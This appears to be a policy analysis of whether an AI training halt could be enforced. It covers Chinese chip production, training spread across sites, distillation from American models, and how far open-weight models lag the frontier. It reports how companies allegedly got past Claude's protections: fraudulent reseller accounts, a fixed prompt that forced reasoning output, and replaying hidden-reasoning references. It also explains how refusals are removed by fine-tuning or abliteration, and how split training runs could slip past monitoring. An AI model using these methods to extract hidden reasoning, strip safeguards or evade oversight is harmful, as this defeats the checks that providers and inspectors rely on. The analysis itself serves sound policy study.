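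TSMC, the leading processor manufacturer, can fit about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre with the process Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. China's best manufacturer, SMIC, manages 113 million. SMIC lags partly because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. It has to print a single layer in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements for those machines until after 2030.

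High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest limit on China. It is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce this memory in quantity.

Several developments could ease these bottlenecks. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its production of this memory from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Using those figures, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Huawei has also partly worked around the shortage. Half the Ascend chips it plans for 2026 use slower, more ordinary memory, which suits the stage when a running model reads its input. New methods that need less memory bandwidth would help such chips further.

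Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits vertically, but its first AI chip of this kind isn't due until 2030. A new way of making chips without giant factories would do more to spread production than any of this. Barnett thinks this is unlikely to happen soon, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Monitors would then have to watch a second large supply chain, though it would still have few factories. The number of factories would matter less than which governments control them.

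### China's chips against the halt and against Nvidia

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years, and Epoch AI expects them to stay that far behind until at least 2030.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images. From that count they worked out how much heat the buildings can shed, how much power the computers can therefore use, and how many chips that power could run. Three buildings appeared to be in operation, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. The estimated total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval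 of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap won't close soon, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Export controls have kept China well behind in building the most capable systems, but they haven't come close to keeping it below the ceiling that matters under a halt, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. At 40% utilisation, Horinger could perform 10^24 operations in under nine hours and 10^26 in about 36 days.

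Horinger would be easy to monitor, since researchers with commercial satellite images could see its cooling fans turning. But only about 11% of the 910C chips sold by March 2026 had gone there, and some of the rest may be in places that are much harder to see from above.

These calculations assume that Ascend chips train models as smoothly as Nvidia's, which is doubtful. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they still couldn't complete a run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind, but Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call the software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak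 and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible.

In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). In a two-hour sample, the system produced about 138 tokens a second for each stream of text. DeepSeek also published the code, which makes it easier for other developers to use the chips. These results cover only running a finished model. Training puts much heavier demands on the links between chips, and DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train on Huawei chips failed. Still, any Nvidia chips that DeepSeek no longer needs for serving customers can be used for training.

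Few of these chips seem likely to spread abroad for now. Shilov (2026) reports that Huawei has shelved their global rollout because it can't meet demand at home (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

### Training one model at many sites

A limit on the size of a cluster works only if a large training run needs a large cluster. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process a different batch of data and calculate how the model's parameters should change. They combine their results before starting the next batch. They do this constantly, so they need extremely fast connections, which are simplest to provide when all the chips are in one place.

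Researchers have found ways to send less data between sites during training. Each site can train its own copy of the model for a while, then combine its changes with those from the other sites. The copies diverge between these exchanges, so reaching the same result may take more computing. Slow or broken sites can also hold up the others.

Public experiments have been small by frontier standards. An early example is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on machines spread over several countries. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens of text. This took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/8,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

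Such comparisons probably understate the danger, because today nobody with a large budget has much reason to spread a training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect a ban to change that. They describe a large run split among several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and conclude that inspectors dealing with a well-resourced state may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Training across scattered sites could weaken the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. One set of that size, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. (The draft's figure of two years assumes 8-bit arithmetic and higher utilisation.) Twenty sets, with roughly 325 chips in total, could reach it in 90 days if splitting them up caused no loss of efficiency. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 2,000 sets. In practice the efficiency losses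 would be considerable, and 2,000 sites would be hard to organise in secret. The limit therefore protects better against a frontier-sized run than against one just over the 10^24 FLOP ceiling.

Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as a possible answer. Training takes several times as much memory as running the same model, because the chips must also store the calculations used to update it. A site with little memory therefore can't hold a large model in training. Splitting the model itself between sites would avoid this limit in principle, but the sites would have to exchange data at almost every step, which slow connections make impractical. The MIRI draft already includes such a cap, at 1,280 gigabytes.

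Scher and Thiergart favour restricting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, which can carry the text that users send and receive but not the much larger updates that sites exchange in training. This limit needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check it without seeing the owner's code, but it does not restrict hardware that they never found.

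To find undeclared hardware, Barnett mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic and assigning the search to intelligence agencies. A competent adversary might defeat the traffic checks. A halt could also restrict research on distributed training before the methods improve, as the MIRI draft would.

If all this were not enough, governments could lower the limit on unmonitored clusters. They might have to lower the memory cap anyway, since better methods let small models match older, larger ones. Each reduction would bring more ordinary owners under inspection, first universities and small firms, and eventually people with a few powerful chips at home.

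## Distillation: training on a stronger model's outputs

A developer that can't get enough chips can also save computing by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one that someone else has paid to train. This is called distillation, and the two models are called the student and the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is controversial.

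A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or word fragment. In the original distillation method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student model learns to match all of the teacher model's probabilities. This requires access to the teacher's internals. With that access, a developer can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body. An outsider who pays to use a model over the internet usually sees only text, so the student learns to imitate that text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls this training on synthetic data.

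### From prompts to a trained student

Much of what the public knows about distillation in practice comes from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. It accused Chinese companies of copying Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and again in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). These are a competitor's allegations, but they describe each step in detail.

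The developer starts by choosing prompts that exercise the skills it wants its model to learn, such as coding or using tools. Staff can write the prompts, a model can generate thousands of variations, or the developer can reuse its customers' requests. According to Anthropic, the phone maker Xiaomi saved sessions between users and its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude.

Then the developer collects the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. A reasoning trace shows the steps to an answer, and similar steps often work on other problems. Providers therefore tend to hide the full reasoning or show only a summary. Alibaba got around this by adding a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, used a different method. Claude attaches a coded reference to its hidden reasoning when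 it replies, and Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

The developer needs to filter the stronger model's outputs. A program can check answers in maths and code, and a model can grade them in other subjects. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, sent captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up, and Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days.

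The developer then fine-tunes the student by training it to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. This takes little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass over that data with a 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs roughly $1,600 at $2.95 per H100-hour. Buying the tokens would cost far more, about $100,000 at the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for output from Claude Opus 4.8.

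Even with several passes, this step uses less than 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval, and far less than the draft's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. A limit on training compute therefore does almost nothing to stop the copying itself.

The last step is usually reinforcement learning. The student attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The teacher can also write the tasks or score the attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria.

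### What copying saves

Distillation most obviously saves money on data, since a developer no longer has to pay experts to write thousands of worked solutions. It also reduces the exploration a model needs to do. A weak model almost never solves hard problems, which leaves reinforcement learning with almost nothing to reward, but training on a teacher's examples first makes it good enough to solve some. Even *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a sceptical essay, grants that frontier models' outputs are a very efficient way to start.

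The follower also avoids some failed experiments, because it can see what good output looks like. But Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs.

Distillation can't replace a strong base model, and the base model takes most of the computing. The R1 results show how much depends on the student. DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, and the smaller ones kept much less of its ability:

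| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (competition maths, mostly easier) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

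The smallest student model keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, so judging by MATH alone would overstate how close it comes to R1.

A follower near the frontier also needs chips and skilled staff. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. However much text Moonshot had from Claude, it would still have had to train a model that size. Moonshot then had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the capacity to meet demand.

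### A controlled experiment

Companies don't publish what their models would have scored without distillation, so the clearest comparisons come from small academic experiments. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on maths solutions from three commercial models. They had about 5,000 training problems for each of two tests, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). As a control, they trained another copy of the model on only the questions and final answers.

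| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Outputs of Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Outputs of GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On the easy problems, nearly all of the improvement came from the teachers' worked solutions. On the harder ones, most of it came from final answers alone, and the teachers' solutions added between 1 and 5 percentage points.

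The experiment confirms that text bought from a commercial model can transfer a skill, even when the provider summarises the reasoning. It provides little evidence about models near the frontier, which are hundreds of times larger and learn from far more examples. It also left out reinforcement learning, and both tests are easy by current standards.

The low MATH scores are not a limit on distillation, since the 1.5B student of R1, half the size of this Llama model, scored 83.9%. That student had a different teacher, far more data and a base model that was probably better at maths to begin with, so the comparison does not show which of the three mattered most.

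### The campaigns against American models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one as Anthropic banned it. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting exchanges, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

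The numbers in the September disclosure are much larger:

| Company | February disclosure | September disclosure | Period covered in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
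| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given | – |

Anthropic also alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models and collect the traffic.

Not all of these exchanges became training data, so a count of them overstates how much the student models learned from. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models'. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period, and Anthropic says it kept at least a portion of the exchanges for training. The count may also omit purchased transcripts and traffic that Anthropic failed to trace.

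Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens each. If the other companies' exchanges were as long, DeepSeek's 150,000 in the February disclosure would have yielded about a billion tokens, which is less than it took to distil R1. Alibaba's 151 million would have yielded more than a trillion, a large dataset even for pre-training.

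In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI took up the accusations in a joint advisory on the copying of American models. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the copying.

OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July, a White House official alleged that Moonshot had distilled American models on a large scale and used banned Nvidia chips. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI accused Moonshot of doing so on 30 September, Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

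The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment in July.

China's Ministry of Commerce answered on their behalf. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July, said that the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry rejected the joint advisory on similar grounds on 9 September, calling distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry's two arguments are in some tension, since one disputes that the copying happened and the other defends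 it as normal.

Everyone involved has a stake in whether the accusations are believed. Anthropic sells a competing product and supports export controls on chips. Rapid Chinese progress could suggest that those controls have failed, but Anthropic argues that the progress depends in significant part on copying American models. The accusations also give Washington grounds for sanctions, which Beijing wants to prevent. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the accusations as the start of a new round of technology controls. Moonshot has good reason to avoid being seen as a copier, since it was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

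The claims of copying may be right even though they come from interested parties. Anthropic says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Some support also comes from outside the industry. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that eight researchers from seven institutions described a way to recover hidden reasoning, and that their findings implicated Kimi and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It seems very likely that large-scale copying took place, but this evidence does not show how much it helped.

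### How much of the followers' progress it explains

The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. Scale and sophistication show how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models, which the advisory does not estimate.

Some of its details are also hard to believe. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that August and September. Later updates to V3 might have drawn on them, but not by mid-2025. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, which makes Fable, reports only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the attempts on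 Fable it describes were by Zhipu, not Moonshot.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with keeping the US lead, is more careful in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026). It treats the counts of exchanges as allegations, recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains, and concedes that benchmarks alone can't distinguish home-grown progress from copying.

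SCSP's figures show that more distillation doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between the best American and Chinese models. Reading values off an Epoch AI chart of overall capability, SCSP puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025. By November 2025 it had widened to about 9 points, although the agencies describe distillation throughout that year. The gap might have widened further without distillation. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 5 points.

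Sceptics of distillation's importance credit the followers' own work for their progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that distillation is useful at the start but far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing it is unlikely to slow Chinese companies massively. Researchers quoted by Taboga attributed R1's low cost to its architecture, heavy use of reinforcement learning and clever engineering. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that after the White House accused Moonshot, other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

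Followers can also copy a method without using the stronger model's outputs. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

Epoch AI's rough estimate, the most useful one available, is that distillation lets a developer approach a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin. Distilling R1 reduced pre-training compute by a factor of hundreds or more when judged by MATH alone, but only by a factor of several when judged by GPQA. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so distillation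 contributed at most a factor of six in that case.

If "several" means three to five, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would perform as though it had a third to a half. That advantage is large enough to make the strongest sceptical claims hard to accept, but the company would still have to close the remaining gap with its own research or more chips.

The saving also puts a follower ahead in time. If the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a three- to fivefold saving puts the follower six to eight months ahead of where it would otherwise be. If it falls threefold a year, the same saving gives a lead of 12 to 18 months. This head start doesn't change the rate of progress, so a follower that lost its teacher models would fall back once and then continue at about its old pace. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts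 a temporary setback, worst for independent companies that lack the large technology firms' own data.

### Copying when the frontier has stopped

A halt like the one in the MIRI draft would leave the existing teacher models in place, and followers could keep training on their outputs for years. But the teacher models would stop improving, and followers could not surpass them by copying alone.

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, build this limit into an economic model of the market. They assume that a student trained on n tokens from a teacher reaches the quality

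q(n) = q_max − k / n^t

where k is a positive constant, t lies between 0 and 1, and q_max is always below the teacher's own quality. More data helps, but less and less. If t is 0.5, for instance, the student needs four times as many tokens to halve its remaining distance from q_max. Sen and colleagues justify the ceiling on the grounds that copying creates no information that the teacher didn't already have. This is an assumption rather than an experimental result, but it fits the R1 figures, where every student scored below its teacher on all three tests.

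Distillation therefore increases the number of developers who can match a halted frontier much more than the number who can pass it. But it also gives developers a better starting point, and they have several ways to go further.

A developer can train a student on the outputs of several teachers. If one model is best at coding and another at biology, a student that learned from both might be better overall than either. The American agencies say that Chinese companies already try to take the best abilities of each model. The gain is limited because, in each subject, the student still has no better examples to learn from than the strongest teacher's outputs.

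Filtering the teacher's answers can also allow the student to outperform the teacher. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. If a developer asks it 22 times, there is a 90% chance that at least one answer is correct, and a reliable check can identify the correct ones. A student trained only on those might solve such problems more reliably than the teacher. The extra information comes from the checking, so this works much better in maths and programming than in subjects where answers are hard to check.

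Further reinforcement learning is the biggest exception, because the student learns from the results of its own attempts and isn't limited by the teacher's ability. Epoch AI thinks followers will probably need to do this anyway if they want models that reason well in many settings. But it takes far more computing than copying. Taboga cites a cost of about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning. At $2 per chip-hour and the 40% utilisation of ordinary training, that buys about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the MIRI draft's ceiling for further training of an existing model. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true figure may be lower. Inspectors would still have a chance of noticing this stage, but would almost certainly miss the fine-tuning.

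A developer can also use the teacher model as a research assistant. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and to work on the architecture of Alibaba's models. A developer could similarly use an existing frontier model to look for ways to surpass it, without imitating its answers.

Developers could try to limit distillation by keeping their best models private. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. If the strongest models stay private, copying brings followers only up to the best model they can use, somewhat short of the frontier. Providers can also screen accounts, hide their models' reasoning and alter the answers they give suspicious users, though Allouah and colleagues found that such alterations protect much less against a copier who concentrates on the most useful examples.

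Withdrawing access to closed models now would not end distillation, because companies can keep reusing the transcripts they have collected, and anyone can download a strong open-weight model and generate more. According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the best open-weight models are now good enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers. For example, the American start-up Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports.

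Distillation would also allow a breach of the halt to spread. If a developer secretly passed the agreed level, it would help others only if it sold access to the model or published the parameters. Every developer behind it could then train on the model's outputs, and the fine-tuning would be too small for inspectors to find.

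## Open-weight releases and how far they lag the frontier

Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities far more directly than distillation does, because it gives a full copy to people who could never have paid to train such a model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would forbid that training run, which would cost about $12 million at $2.95 per H100-hour, but the resulting weights are free to download.

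### What a release hands over

The most immediate gain for someone running an open-weight model is privacy from its developer. A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban a customer or withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models.

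In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai (Zhipu), used security fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to attack the unpatched code. It produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Such fixes are public before the update reaches users. The provider of a closed model would at least have had a chance to notice and close the account.

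Downloaders can also retrain the model. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, but a user with the parameters can fine-tune the refusals away. Another technique, abliteration, finds the internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the parameters to suppress it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards of Z.ai's previous model by prompting alone. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. (CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

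Open-weight releases matter for a halt because anyone who downloads the weights can start training where the original developer stopped. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier. SemiAnalysis describes the main addition as a round of post-training. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could have tried the same, though few have Z.ai's data and staff.

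The same freedoms are useful to honest users, who can keep their data in-house, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because the guardrails on American models hindered the work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026), a critic named Papadatos replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

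Nobody can take back an open-weight release. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 744 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A government could make websites delete the file, but people would still have their saved copies and could make more from any one of them. A later safety fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. Axios reports that Z.ai itself conceded it would have no control over how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

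### The hardware needed to run one

Memory is the main constraint. A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in the chips' fast memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The table gives the minimum for the parameters alone, and a working system needs more memory for the text it is processing.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | H100s at 8 bits | H100s at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
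| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 31 GB | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 744 GB | 10 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 35 | 18 |

Kimi K3 needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. That exceeds the MIRI draft's cap of 1,280 gigabytes, so anyone running it normally would need a declared site. GLM-5.3 fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes in total and about half the computing capacity the draft allows, so a private owner could run it without telling anyone. A user could still run Kimi K3 under the cap by compressing it further, which would reduce its quality, or by keeping most of it in ordinary computer memory rather than on the chips, which would make its answers very slow.

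Few users need to own the hardware. In September, a server with eight B200s, more than enough to run GLM-5.3, rented for $54 an hour. Hosting companies also sell access to open models by the token. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

### Measurements of the lag

Epoch AI measures how far open models lag closed ones by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finding when closed models were at the level of the best open one. In October 2025, it estimated the average lag at 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). The lag has varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for several weeks in 2024.

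By May 2026, open models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. For every day since January, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The test is lenient, since an open model counts as level if it wins in at least 5% of simulated re-scorings. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average lag is six months.

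Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025), so judged by scores alone it was at least five months behind. The rise in the average lag from three months to four does not establish a trend, because it falls within the earlier estimate's margin of error and Epoch AI had changed its averaging method.

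CAISI found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It judged the model about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI found that the gap keeps widening, but that is a reading of CAISI's chart. In the text of its evaluation, CAISI says only that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. CAISI next found a smaller gap, judging GLM-5.2 in July to be comparable to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but two models are too few to show that the gap is closing.

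AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on 70 short cyber tasks and just under seven months behind on simulated network attacks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| What was measured | Date | Lag |
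|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, average since January 2023 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, overall capability | July 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
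| Barry, GLM-5.3, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

Across 17 benchmarks, open models trail closed ones by roughly four to six months on public tests, whose questions developers could have seen, and by eight to ten months on private ones. The lag is the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open model does. By this measure, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. This is better evidence than CAISI's chart that the gap is widening.

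CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro follow the same pattern:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
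| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |

The private tests may show a larger gap partly because they are harder. Most leading models nearly master the two public tests where DeepSeek's model did well, which leaves little room for a gap to show. Developers of open models may also be training harder for the public tests, but DeepSeek's model did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public too.

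Private tests can understate the abilities of Chinese models. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and first reproducing one of the developer's results.

The studies also differ in which models they compare and how they measure the lag. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, whether open or closed, so its figures match an open-closed lag only while the best Chinese models are open. Some studies measure the time from one release to another, while Epoch AI's May figure averages the lag over every day, including the weeks before a new open model replaces an ageing one.

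These estimates exclude models that a company has built but not shown to anyone outside. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before launch, and an open model matches it six months after launch, the real lag is nine months. Epoch AI therefore expects its figure to understate the gap.

The May estimate may also be out of date. The best closed model on Epoch's index scored 159 then, and in November Bogaart and colleagues reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That 15-point rise is nearly twice the eight-point gap between open and closed models in the spring. For demanding tasks, the safest working assumption seems to be that open models lag the best released closed models by six to ten months, and unreleased ones by some unknown amount more.

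### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the weights for release by 27 July. The model is nearly three times the size of the company's Kimi K2. It looked close to the frontier on general ability, five points behind Claude Fable 5 in the comparison SCSP cites.

Government testers found a wider gap in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

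The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

That single success matters more for misuse than the average, because an attacker who can run the model privately can keep trying. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a well-protected company would be a much harder target. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the model's uneven abilities, though these tests can't establish that.

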